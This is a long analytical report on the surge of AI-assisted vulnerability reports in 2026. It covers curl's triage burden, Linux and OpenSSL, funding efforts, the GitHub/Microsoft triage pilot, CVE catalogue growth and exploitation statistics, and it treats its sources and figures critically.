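The harness determines how much of a model's ability is usable. It directs the model to the right passage and filters out most of the wrong answers. This is how GPT-OSS-20b went from never recognising the corrected FreeBSD code to recognising it every time. For ordinary memory errors, a good harness around a cheap model can probably do most of what Mythos Preview does. There is much less evidence of this for subtle flaws.

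People's contribution is the hardest to measure because none of these experiments varied it. People picked the file for Vidoc and Semgrep, and AISLE's staff decided which of the scanner's top findings were worth reporting. Otto's case suggests that a model can take over some of this work on easy targets. On hardened software, the companies with the best results all employ specialists. A fair test would give Mythos Preview and a cheaper model the same harness, budget and whole codebase, and have the maintainers judge every report without knowing which model wrote it.

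## What open-source maintainers receive and how much gets fixed

When an AI model finds a flaw in open-source software, a maintainer usually has to decide whether it is real and, if so, fix it. The best record of this work comes from curl, whose developers publish both accepted and rejected reports.

### Curl's reports since 2025

Curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. The bounty helped find 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg writes that a little over 15% of reports used to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in flaws that language models had invented or exaggerated. Curl stopped paying on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive.

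Reports dropped off in February, then rose again in March to about double the 2025 rate, but this time most were good. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the confirmed share at 15–16%, as high as before the invented reports arrived. Nearly every report now involved AI, which he could tell from the wording and from duplicates too detailed and alike for people to have written separately.

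| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | A little over 15% |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week in September | Below 5% |
| March–April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Week to November 21, 2026 | 8 | None |

Ending the bounty probably drove away some of the people who had sent invented flaws, but it cannot explain why so many good reports arrived. Better models are the likelier reason, because other projects saw the same change. Developers from 27 of them, including Django, Wireshark and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg so when he asked on social media. He calls the poll unscientific, and people with the problem were more likely to answer, but it suggests that curl was no longer unusual. It had been in 2025, when reports to comparable bounty programmes, such as those of Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly.

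The number of confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in 2026 exceeded its developers' forecasts. In April, Stenberg expected the project to publish about 50 that year, and in late May the developers projected 55. They had published 45 by mid-September, according to his weekly email, Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*. The October release added 24, a record. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* lists another 19 for the release due on December 9, which would bring the year's total to 88.

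The reports come in bursts. For about a week in October, curl received around ten a day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, but a month later it received eight in a week. The share of recent reports that are confirmed is also hard to compare with April's 15–16%, because curl has since raised its threshold for classing a bug as a low-severity vulnerability. It now takes most reports through its public issue tracker, where Stenberg finds them harder to count.

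### What twice as many reports cost

Suppose a small project receives 20 vulnerability reports a month, each report takes three hours of the team's time to check, and each confirmed vulnerability takes another 15 hours to fix, test, release and describe in an advisory. These hours are assumptions. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, says only that assessing a report takes from hours to several days and usually involves several people.

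| Reports a month | Confirmed share | Vulnerabilities | Hours checking | Hours fixing and publishing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 1 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| 40 | 5% | 2 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| 20 | 15% | 3 | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| 40 | 15% | 6 | 120 | 90 | 210 |

Doubling the reports doubles the work if the confirmed share stays the same. But curl went roughly from the first row to the last, where the volume doubles, the confirmed share triples and the work rises from 75 hours to 210. Different assumptions would change these figures, but the work would still more than double as long as a confirmed report takes longer to handle than a false one.

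Few projects can find those hours. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg writes that other members of curl's security team might have only three hours a week for the project. At that rate, the hours in the first row would take about six people and those in the last about 16.

The table also leaves out ordinary bugs. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports identified a real bug that did not affect security. At that rate, the last row would include 17 such bugs a month, which would add about 50 hours if each took three hours to fix.

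Maintainers of the project in the first row work 75 hours for every vulnerability they fix, compared with 35 hours for those in the last row. Users of the last project are better off because more vulnerabilities get fixed, but its maintainers have almost three times as much work.

### Why a valid report takes more work

A maintainer can close a report after recognising that the flaw is invented, but a real flaw creates more work. In May, Stenberg described spending almost all his days verifying claims, judging how important they were, writing patches, working out when each bug had entered the code and writing detailed advisories, all while corresponding with the researchers and the rest of the team. *Open source was not ready for AI-speed contributions*, a post on the developer blog frenck.dev, makes the same point about curl, that better AI-assisted work "is still work".

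Curl's developers have considered dismissing all low-severity reports. But if they refuse to assign a CVE number to a genuine vulnerability, another organisation can assign one through the CVE system's appeals process. The developers who sell support for curl are also committed to providing secure releases.

Publishing a fix brings more reports. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes an "army of AI-using researchers" who check each new set of fixes for omissions and similar mistakes nearby. This scrutiny is useful, and Big Sleep found its SQLite bug in a similar way, but it means that a release with many fixes leads to another busy month for maintainers.

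AI-written reports are also slow to read. Stenberg complains that they run to hundreds of lines even for simple bugs and often repeat themselves. He finds them good at supplying a demonstration that triggers the flaw, which reporters used to find hard. He notes that they have trouble telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, as human reporters do. In June an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. Curl's team had accepted one as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* described the result.

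Stenberg wrote in January that debunking false reports also took a serious mental toll and wasted time. But he calls the present situation much harder, because the team cannot in good conscience ignore a real flaw. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours, and he worried about his teammates.

A report from September shows why maintainers keep reading them. Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to find the high-severity use-after-free in curl that earlier AI searches had missed. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours of receiving the report on September 15 and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The researchers had shown that the flaw could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer, though Stenberg considers a successful attack unlikely because it would require many conditions to be met at once. The discovery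 persuaded him to enrol curl in the scanner programme, which first produced 45 more reports, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*.

### The Linux kernel and other projects

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May 2026 that the kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Infosecurity Magazine, he said this was because different researchers were finding the same flaws with the same AI tools. Researchers who report to a private list cannot see what others have already sent. A personal blog post, *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, says the kernel responded by moving such reports to a public channel.

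OpenSSL's team told Infosecurity in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, nearly an eightfold rise. The figures do not show how many of the reports were correct.

Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's technology chief, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, while some projects now got hundreds at once. Many of the people sending them could not answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. The article appeared in March, shortly after a free agent called OpenClaw made it easy to search projects and submit reports automatically.

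*Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) reports that researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel "at record scale" and that more projects are opening one. The curl team tried the channel in February and gave it up after a month, partly because GitHub emailed them the full text of each secret report and they could not publish the reports they had rejected.

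Projects may lose the only people who know how to repair them. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop working on it in April 2027, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. If nobody replaces them, curl may drop support for the library that summer. The announcement Stenberg quotes does not mention AI or vulnerability reports, so it is not evidence that reports drove the maintainers away.

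### Asking reporters to wait

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Stenberg (2026) went further, announcing in *curl summer of bliss* that the curl project would not handle vulnerability reports from anyone in July. CVE rules require projects that assign their own CVE numbers, as curl does, to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg judged the risk small and expected that the organisation above curl in the CVE system could assign a number in an emergency.

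It never had to. The only report that month went to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. In August he said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The developers had rested and gone back to reviewing new features, and several other projects had also taken time off.

But the pause carried a risk, because the use-after-free was already in curl in July and anyone who found it then would have had no official way to report it. Stenberg also expected a rush of saved-up reports in August. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 23, 2026* describes reports as trickling in at first, but four weeks later curl had 20 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release.

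Since October 26, the curl team has required anyone who finds a low- or medium-severity flaw to report it in public. Only high- and critical-severity reports stay private. More than 90% of past submissions fell below high severity, so most reports should now be public. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes, and that companies distributing curl can prepare sooner. He admits that the change also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit flaws, and he sees no way to avoid this.

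That is a reasonable trade for minor flaws, especially since others with AI tools are likely to find them anyway. It depends on curl's developers rating severity correctly from a first report, and on researchers not mistaking a serious flaw for a minor one. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem. The early signs are good. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* notes that newcomers were picking up the public reports and sending fixes. But when 25 more low-severity findings arrived from OSS Scanner in early December, the team had to put them aside until after the release.

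### Money for maintainers

In March 2026 seven companies, including GitHub, pledged $12.5 million for open-source security. If an experienced engineer costs $150,000 a year, that would pay for about 83 years of work. It would greatly help a few dozen projects, but not the many thousands that companies rely on. It is also a single pledge, while vulnerability reports keep arriving.

GitHub also runs the Secure Open Source Fund, which offers each chosen project $10,000, three weeks of security training, a subscription to GitHub's AI coding assistant and $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. The cash would pay the same engineer for about three and a half weeks. The credits can pay for more searching and testing, but not for someone to read the results. According to the trade publication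 ChannelLife, GitHub is also investing in its private reporting system and says that more than 280,000 maintainers are eligible for free tools. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, sell versions of these products, so the help also brings them users.

Stenberg wants companies that use curl to buy support contracts, which would pay for more developers. Paying customers kept their support during the July pause, which gave other companies a reason to sign up, but none did. He took this to mean that commercial users were not worried. They may also not have known about the pause, or that their products contained curl.

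### Thousands of findings, 99 reports

GitHub and Microsoft tried another way to help, running a pilot in which they did most of the triage before maintainers saw anything. GitHub reports in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in 20 reached a maintainer.

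The Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026) describes how Microsoft and GitHub looked for vulnerabilities in six projects that GitHub's fund had supported: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model searched the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix, spending about two days on each project.

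By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. Maintainers accepted at least 55 of the reports, and may have accepted others that they had not yet fixed.

The pilot's result is much better than Anthropic's, where maintainers had patched roughly 12% of the reported findings by early November. The comparison favours the pilot because its six projects had volunteered and received only about 16 reports each, all with a proposed fix. Anthropic reported to hundreds of projects, some of which may have nobody available to reply. Still, the pilot suggests that maintainers can fix most of what they receive when someone else has checked it first. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports made the work much faster.

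The pilot had seven researchers for six projects, a level of support that would be hard to provide for every open-source project. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model alongside the results, so it had a commercial reason to present the pilot well. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time.

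The same Microsoft group has also searched the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) states that the group's 59 reports led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE records. The kernel project assigns CVE numbers to fixes so freely that the 33 records are weak evidence of severity. Eight working exploits, each of which gave a local user complete control of the machine, are better evidence.

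### From a fix to a user's computer

In the pilot, 41 of the 55 fixes were not yet in a release. The next release normally includes such fixes, but sometimes maintainers fix the development code and forget to backport the fix (copy it to the older version that people are using).

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, searches for fixes that maintainers never backported. He says in an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), that his automated search has produced thousands of results, including serious flaws in popular projects. He blames manual work more than ignorance. Maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, he says, but only they knew which versions still needed the fix, and many had no automation to remind them or didn't use what they had. The changes often included the security advisory's number, so he could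 find them easily, and an attacker could do so just as easily.

Orca sells security products, and the thousands of automated results are not all confirmed vulnerabilities. A fix missing from an older version may not matter if that version lacks the faulty feature. But missing fixes are likely to become more common as the number of fixes grows, because each one is another that someone could forget to apply to older versions.

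Curl's experience shows how much work it takes to backport fixes to older versions. Each vulnerability can need up to three patches, one for each old version. In August Stenberg and a colleague prepared 93 patches for three older versions of curl and offered them only to paying customers. October's release required another 55 patches, and December's required 43. Users who do not pay must move to the latest release or wait for whoever supplied their copy of curl to update it.

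Sometimes users cannot tell who supplied their copy of the software. In 2026, a large American power company asked Stenberg to update a curl file on its Windows computers after a scanner found known vulnerabilities in it. He could not help, because thousands of Windows programs include their own copy of curl, and only the maker of the program that installed this one could replace it safely. The company first had to work out which program that was. Curl's developers may have fixed the flaws long before and recorded them as fixed, even though they remained in the company's copy.

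Commercial software makers are also releasing more patches. Microsoft issued a record 622 fixes in July 2026, though the total does not show how many of these flaws AI found. Microsoft combines most Windows fixes into one update, so customers do not install 622 separate patches. Large organisations still have to test updates against their own systems before installing them widely, and Bank of America brought in more contractors to handle the extra work.

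Hurried patching can itself cause failures. Some press reports blamed it for the November 2026 outages that Hendrix and Faler list, at Microsoft, Apple and three other large organisations. This is plausible, since an update can restart a service or break something that depends on the old behaviour. But the evidence is mainly that the outages happened while many organisations were patching. Large organisations also have outages in ordinary weeks, and these five could have different causes. Until the organisations publish what went wrong, the evidence that hurried patching caused the outages is weak.

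### Patches and proofs written by AI

AI can also write some of the patches. Many of the 45 reports that curl received from OSS Scanner in November included a patch. Stenberg found a few of the patches almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. After about two weeks, the team still had 11 of the 41 real problems to fix.

AI has helped curl more by bringing in volunteers. More than 200 people contributed code to curl in the first eleven months of 2026, more than in any previous year, and many of them clearly used AI tools. Some take on the public reports and propose fixes. Stenberg welcomes this, although he now spends more time reviewing other people's changes. Not every contributor understands what their tool has written, and some answer questions by pasting more AI-generated text. In October curl limited each contributor to two open proposals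 at a time, whether or not they use AI.

Proofs of correctness could reduce the number of reports. A computer-checked proof can establish that a program never makes a particular kind of error, whatever its input. For the photo viewer, it could show that no caption length will make the program write past its 64 spaces. Maintainers could then reject any report of that error without investigating it. But a proof covers only the stated property and the version checked. It would not reveal that the viewer sends private photos to a stranger unless somebody had also specified that it must not.

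Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language such as Rust has a similar limit. It would have prevented only a minority of curl's vulnerabilities in 2026. Somebody used AI agents that autumn to convert curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, at a reported cost of $8,600. The conversion took a little over three weeks, during which curl's developers fixed about 200 bugs. Stenberg points out that the Rust version lacks those fixes.

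## Published and exploited vulnerabilities in 2026

Many of the flaws found with AI in 2026 ended up in the CVE catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new records for the year by the afternoon of November 13. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck had given a total of 93,450 four days earlier. The catalogue was growing by fewer than 600 records a day, too slowly to explain the difference between VulnCheck's two totals, so the company probably counts in more than one way. All three counts are roughly double the 2025 total, with seven weeks of the year left.

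FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, had predicted 66,000 records for 2026, but the catalogue passed that number in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). By then experts were projecting 96,000 for the year, and the catalogue passed that total in mid-November.

### When the increase came

Epoch AI publishes monthly counts of CVE records by severity. They add up as follows.

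| Period | Records, 2025 | Records, 2026 | Increase | High or critical, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 11,913 | 14,615 | 23% | 47% |
| April–June | 11,677 | 20,288 | 74% | 49% |
| July–September | 11,535 | 36,930 | 220% | 55% |
| October–November | 7,244 | 34,224 | 372% | 48% |

The catalogue was already growing before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Epoch AI suggests that early use of the model may have added to the March total. The steepest growth began in July, about 90 days after the announcement, when the usual disclosure window for flaws reported in April would have ended. The timing is consistent with a wave of AI discoveries but does not prove that AI caused the increase.

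Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. According to *Google*, a news report on the study by Greig (2026), the study counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. Epoch AI counted 4,275 and 12,252 for the same months. The increase is 113% by Google's count and 187% by Epoch AI's. The two must select or date vulnerabilities differently.

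Epoch AI's monthly total rose by 14% to 26% a month from June to October, but by only 1% in November, to 17,223. One month is not enough to show that the total has peaked, and the daily count in the first days of December was above the November average.

### How serious the new records are

The share of vulnerabilities rated high or critical stayed at about half as the catalogue grew. It should have fallen if AI tools were mostly producing trivial findings. However, the standard scores are generous because they rate only possible impact.

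Google's analysts use a stricter scale. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's writers, told Greig that they call a flaw high-risk if attackers could use it reliably, widely and without major obstacles to do notable direct harm. Google found 131 such flaws in January and 350 in August, according to Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). That is a 167% increase, but the August figure is only about 3% of that month's disclosures. By the standard scores, more than 7,000 of the August records were high or critical. Most of those would presumably have been hard to exploit or of little use to attackers.

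Woollacott also reports that researchers are finding fewer low-risk flaws. In Epoch AI's data, the number of records with a low score rose from 146 in January to 406 in August. Both findings can be true, because a flaw with a medium or high score may still count as low-risk on Google's scale.

Google also found that the flaws AI discovered were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*. This may reflect the searchers' choices as much as the models' abilities. People who run expensive searches tend to point them at software that strangers can reach over a network, and they are more likely to publicise a serious result.

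### How much of the increase comes from AI

Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching is driving "a majority of what we're seeing". Four days earlier, his colleague Garrity had credited Anthropic with only 442 CVE records, or 0.47% of the year's total so far. The two statements are compatible because Garrity's figure covers only Anthropic, while Bressers was talking about everyone who searches with AI.

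Garrity's method also leaves out much of what people find with Anthropic's models. According to VulnCheck, he looks for credits to Anthropic in CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's own ledger, and reads other advisories by hand. Mozilla's or Microsoft's engineers don't have to credit Anthropic when they find a flaw in their own product with Mythos Preview, and neither do independent researchers who use Claude. VulnCheck warns that attribution is incomplete and sometimes inconsistent because organisations fill in the credit field in different ways.

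Nobody has counted how much of the increase in records is due to AI, so Bressers's claim that it is the majority is an expert's estimate. From January to November, the catalogue gained about 63,700 more records than in the same months of 2025, so AI would have to account for nearly 32,000 of them. By the middle of the year, the Berkeley tracker and Garrity's list together contained 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI. Even if all of these had been published since January, they would be only 3% of the records for those six months. VulnCheck also has an interest in the claim, since a large increase in records makes the data it sells more valuable.

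The estimate is still plausible. Epoch AI looked separately at 21 well-known organisations that assign CVE numbers, including Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and Mozilla. In June, those organisations published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity records as in their busiest month before the Mythos Preview announcement. For the whole catalogue, the increase by the same measure was only about 40%. The rise therefore came early and strongly at large, established software makers, many of which had access to the best models. The Apache Software Foundation, a Project Glasswing participant, published over 170% more records, according to VulnCheck. Curl's developers say that nearly every report they now receive involves AI.

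### Other reasons for the increase

The CVE Program has allowed more organisations to assign CVE numbers, so some flaws that would once have gone unrecorded are now catalogued. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability statistics, lists this as one reason for the catalogue's growth. The best-documented example is three WordPress security companies that began numbering plugin flaws on a large scale around 2024 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Their records were already part of the 2025 total, so they cannot explain the growth in 2026. New numbering bodies also cannot explain the jump at Epoch AI's 21 organisations, because that group is fixed.

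According to Forkast, Anthropic became a numbering body on July 28, but only for software it develops, maintains or distributes. It cannot assign numbers to the flaws its models find in other people's software, so this change should have had little effect on the total.

New code probably explains some of the steady growth in vulnerability counts in earlier years, but little of the 2026 jump. AI tools help people write software faster, and more code means more flaws. Some of the new software is also built around AI. VulnCheck found that 28 of the 495 vulnerabilities that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of 2026 were in AI products. But the code of Windows or Red Hat's Linux did not triple in size between spring and summer, and many of the publicised AI discoveries were in code more than ten years old.

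Reporting habits have a larger effect on individual months. Greig notes that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink. Some companies publish many records at once, which can produce a spike even when the rate of discovery hasn't changed. The Linux project has assigned vulnerability numbers liberally to bug fixes since 2024, so this practice cannot by itself explain the rise from 2025 to 2026, but it does mean that more kernel fixes produce more records.

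Epoch AI acknowledges that greater interest in finding bugs may also account for part of the increase. That interest is largely a result of the models and the publicity about them, so its effect is difficult to separate from that of AI. A company that hired extra security staff because of the April announcement would have found more flaws even if Mythos Preview were no better than older models.

### Whether Linux is catching up

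Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) quotes Torvalds's November 8 announcement of a test version of Linux 7.4, in which he wrote that "we *may* be starting to see the tide starting to turn". His evidence came from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. Starovoitov had told him that developers were now fixing BPF bugs faster than new reports arrived.

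Torvalds added that he thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point, and he did not say that the flood of patches had peaked. The test version was large, and AI-assisted fixes made up much of it. The previous one was the largest first test version in the project's history, although an automated tool had made many of its changes. *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) suggests that the size may also be due to developers expecting 7.4 to receive long-term support and wanting their work included.

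A backlog shrinks when fixes outnumber new reports, even if both are rising. Because the Linux project assigns CVE numbers to so many fixes, working through its backlog could keep adding records to the catalogue for months. In that case, a rising count of Linux CVEs would be a sign that the kernel was getting safer.

### Why VulnCheck and Anthropic count differently

Anthropic's dashboard listed 230 CVE records on November 2, about half of the 442 that Garrity counted a week later. Much of the difference probably comes from what each count includes. The dashboard covers only open-source software and lists identifiers only after the disclosure window has closed. Garrity includes any record he can attribute to Anthropic. His first list, in April, had 40 records, including 28 for Firefox and one for NGINX Plus, a commercial product. At least one of the Firefox records dated from February, before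 Mythos Preview was announced.

Gaps in Anthropic's lists may explain some of the rest. In September, Garrity found 70 CVE records on the company's separate CVE list but 82 in the main ledger. Anthropic also updates the lists in occasional large batches, while many developers publish their advisories as soon as they have a fix.

Garrity also writes that he has tracked more than twice as many vulnerabilities as Anthropic has disclosed. This is misleading because he compares his 442 CVE records with only the 217 ledger entries marked as fixed.

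His count has grown from 40 in April to 126 in July and 442 in November. About 70% of the records appeared after his July report, as more disclosure windows closed, so his seven-month average of 63 a month doesn't show how much the pace increased.

### More attacks, and faster ones

Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, more than the 127 it counted in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18, a 71% increase, although the subheading of Woollacott's article gives the increase as "almost 100%".

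Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting n-days, flaws that already have a patch, rather than to a flood of new zero-days. The monthly averages only partly support this. N-days grew much faster, from about 2.5 a month to 7, but zero-days, in Google's narrower sense, also rose from about 8 to 11. That is an increase of more than a third and accounts for about 40% of the 7.5 additional exploited flaws a month, although Woollacott calls it marginal.

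One of Google's examples shows how attackers can use an AI-discovered flaw in an n-day attack. An autonomous research agent from the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, and the developers disclosed the flaw in February. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of the disclosure, and five more groups within a week. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines. Many customers had evidently not installed the patch in time.

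Google suspects that attackers are also using AI to work out exploits from patches, but says only that it is "possible" that they find this easier than searching for new zero-days. The groups that attacked BeyondTrust's customers may have worked out an exploit by hand or copied one from someone else.

VulnCheck's figures also point to faster use of published flaws. The company records the time between the publication of a flaw's CVE record and the first evidence of exploitation. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in 2025, and *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) adds 495 from the first half of 2026.

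| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–4 years after | 209 (24%) | 93 (19%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited almost as many flaws between one day and one month after publication as they did in all of 2025. The number they exploited on or before the day of publication hardly changed, if the half-year figure is doubled. The median delay between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Part of that drop may come from a sharp rise in new records, which makes a larger share of all known flaws recent, rather than from attackers working faster.

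Attackers can be even quicker when a working demonstration of an exploit is public. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks using such a demonstration began within 48 hours of its publication, according to Cornelißen.

### What the 1.4% figure measures

VulnCheck's most quoted figure is that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities. By mid-November 2026, it had recorded 1,363 exploited vulnerabilities for the year, which is 1.4% of 100,222 vulnerabilities and the same share as in the first half. The share had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023, and VulnCheck's totals for 2025 give about 1.8%.

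VulnCheck calculates the ratio by dividing the number of flaws newly found to have been exploited, whatever their age, by the number of new CVE records. About 30% of the exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year, so the ratio is not the share of 2026's vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Zero Day Clock does not calculate such a ratio, because allowing more organisations to assign CVE numbers raises the published total but not the exploited one. The ratio can therefore fall because record-keeping has improved, without any reduction in danger.

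For organisations defending themselves, the number of exploited vulnerabilities matters more than the percentage. If the catalogue doubles in size and the exploited share stays at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. An August episode of Bressers's podcast, Open Source Security (2026), with Garrity as the guest, described that number as not growing from year to year, but VulnCheck's own November total of 1,363 is already 54% higher than the total for all of 2025.

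The number of recorded exploited vulnerabilities rose surprisingly steeply later in the year. VulnCheck recorded 495 in the first six months of 2026 and 868 in the next four and a half. Zero Day Clock, which combines VulnCheck's catalogue with three others, showed 674 for the first eight months. If both sources count in the same way, about as many exploited vulnerabilities were recorded in the ten weeks to mid-November as in the eight months before. Attacks may have increased that much, or VulnCheck may have added a batch of older cases or a new source of reports.

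Google's total of 141 is far smaller than VulnCheck's 495, mainly because the two count differently. Google appears to include only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the same eight months, while VulnCheck includes old flaws and gathers reports from many outside sources. A third of VulnCheck's total were in content management systems, which are software for running websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins.

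### Are AI-found flaws more likely to be exploited?

Garrity compared the 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI with VulnCheck's exploitation data and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, including flaws in Windows, the Linux kernel and BeyondTrust's software. The overall rate was 1.4%, so he concluded that flaws found with AI are no more likely to be exploited than others.

That comparison is weak because the 1.3% is a share of a fixed list of vulnerabilities, while the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws from earlier years. A fairer benchmark would be the share of all recent CVE records that attackers have exploited so far, which must be lower than 1.4%. About 200 of the roughly 35,000 records from the first half of 2026, or 0.6%, showed evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication. Some flaws on the AI list had been public for longer than that, so the 0.6% isn't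 directly comparable with the 1.3% either. The 1.3% is also based on only 14 cases, so allowing for chance, the underlying rate could be anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

The rate is lower for Anthropic's findings. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442, or 0.45%. Most of those records were only a few months old, and some of the flaws, including many of those in Firefox, are of little use to an attacker unless combined with others. Two cases are also too few to rank Anthropic's discoveries against anyone else's. Still, the figures show that an attack does not necessarily follow soon after a capable model finds a vulnerability.

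### A zero-day exploit that Google attributes to AI

In May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the company says the attacker planned to use the exploit on a wide scale, and that Google's discovery of it "may have prevented that from happening".

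Google hedges both parts of the claim. In its announcement, it says it believes AI was used and leaves the supporting evidence to a longer technical report. Investigators can't reliably tell from an exploit's code who or what wrote it. They can look for habits typical of a model, but a person can have the same habits or tidy up a model's work. Records of the attacker's conversations with a model would be stronger evidence, but an AI company normally has those only for its own products.

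Google also has a commercial interest in the claim, since the same announcement promotes Big Sleep and CodeMender, its AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. But its threat analysts investigate attacks professionally, and by May models had already written working exploits in benchmark tests. The claim is credible evidence that at least one attacker had begun to use AI in this way. It gives little indication of how common this is, and Google's average of 11 zero-days a month does not separate those that attackers developed with AI from the rest.

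### Finding flaws and using them in attacks

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The attacker also needs a working exploit, unpatched victims and a reason to prefer the new flaw to one that already works. Old flaws often still work because so many organisations leave them unpatched, so a criminal gains little from a new one. In the first half of 2026, 55 of the vulnerabilities VulnCheck listed as exploited had been public for more than four years.

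The early exploitation counts fit this argument. Cisco Talos (2026), the threat-research group of the network-equipment maker Cisco, reported that the number of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first quarter was roughly in line with 2025. The quarter ended a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the count doesn't cover the period after people had access to stronger models. It does suggest that the growth in vulnerability records already under way early in the year had not brought a matching growth in attacks.

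Cisco Talos has also published a much more alarmed view from one of its researchers, Yuri Kramarz, who argues that AI models now find and exploit flaws too quickly for people to patch them. Cisco is a Glasswing partner and sells security products, so it benefits from this warning. The two positions could both be right, since attackers may have changed little by March while the number of unpatched flaws available to them was growing.

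Attacks also lag behind discoveries. Of the 495 vulnerabilities with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, 304 had been public for more than a month. About 45% of the CVE records published in 2026 up to early December appeared between September and November, so most attacks on those flaws, if they come, are still ahead. Garrity warns that it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with the number of records.

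These counts are also incomplete, because nobody sees every attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that its count may not reflect all zero-day exploitation. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and saw them exploit 61 of its 495 vulnerabilities. Only 12 of those 61 were in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US agency CISA. That catalogue has stricter rules for entry, but a company that relied on it alone would have missed the other 49. A flaw that a careful spy uses against a few targets may never appear in any of these counts.

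Under-reporting affects every year, though, so it can explain a rise or fall only if the share of attacks that people detect has changed. That share may have risen because more companies now watch for attacks on newly published flaws, which would increase the count even if attackers behaved as before. Attackers who use AI to write a different exploit for each target could lower it, because defenders often recognise an attack by its resemblance to earlier ones.

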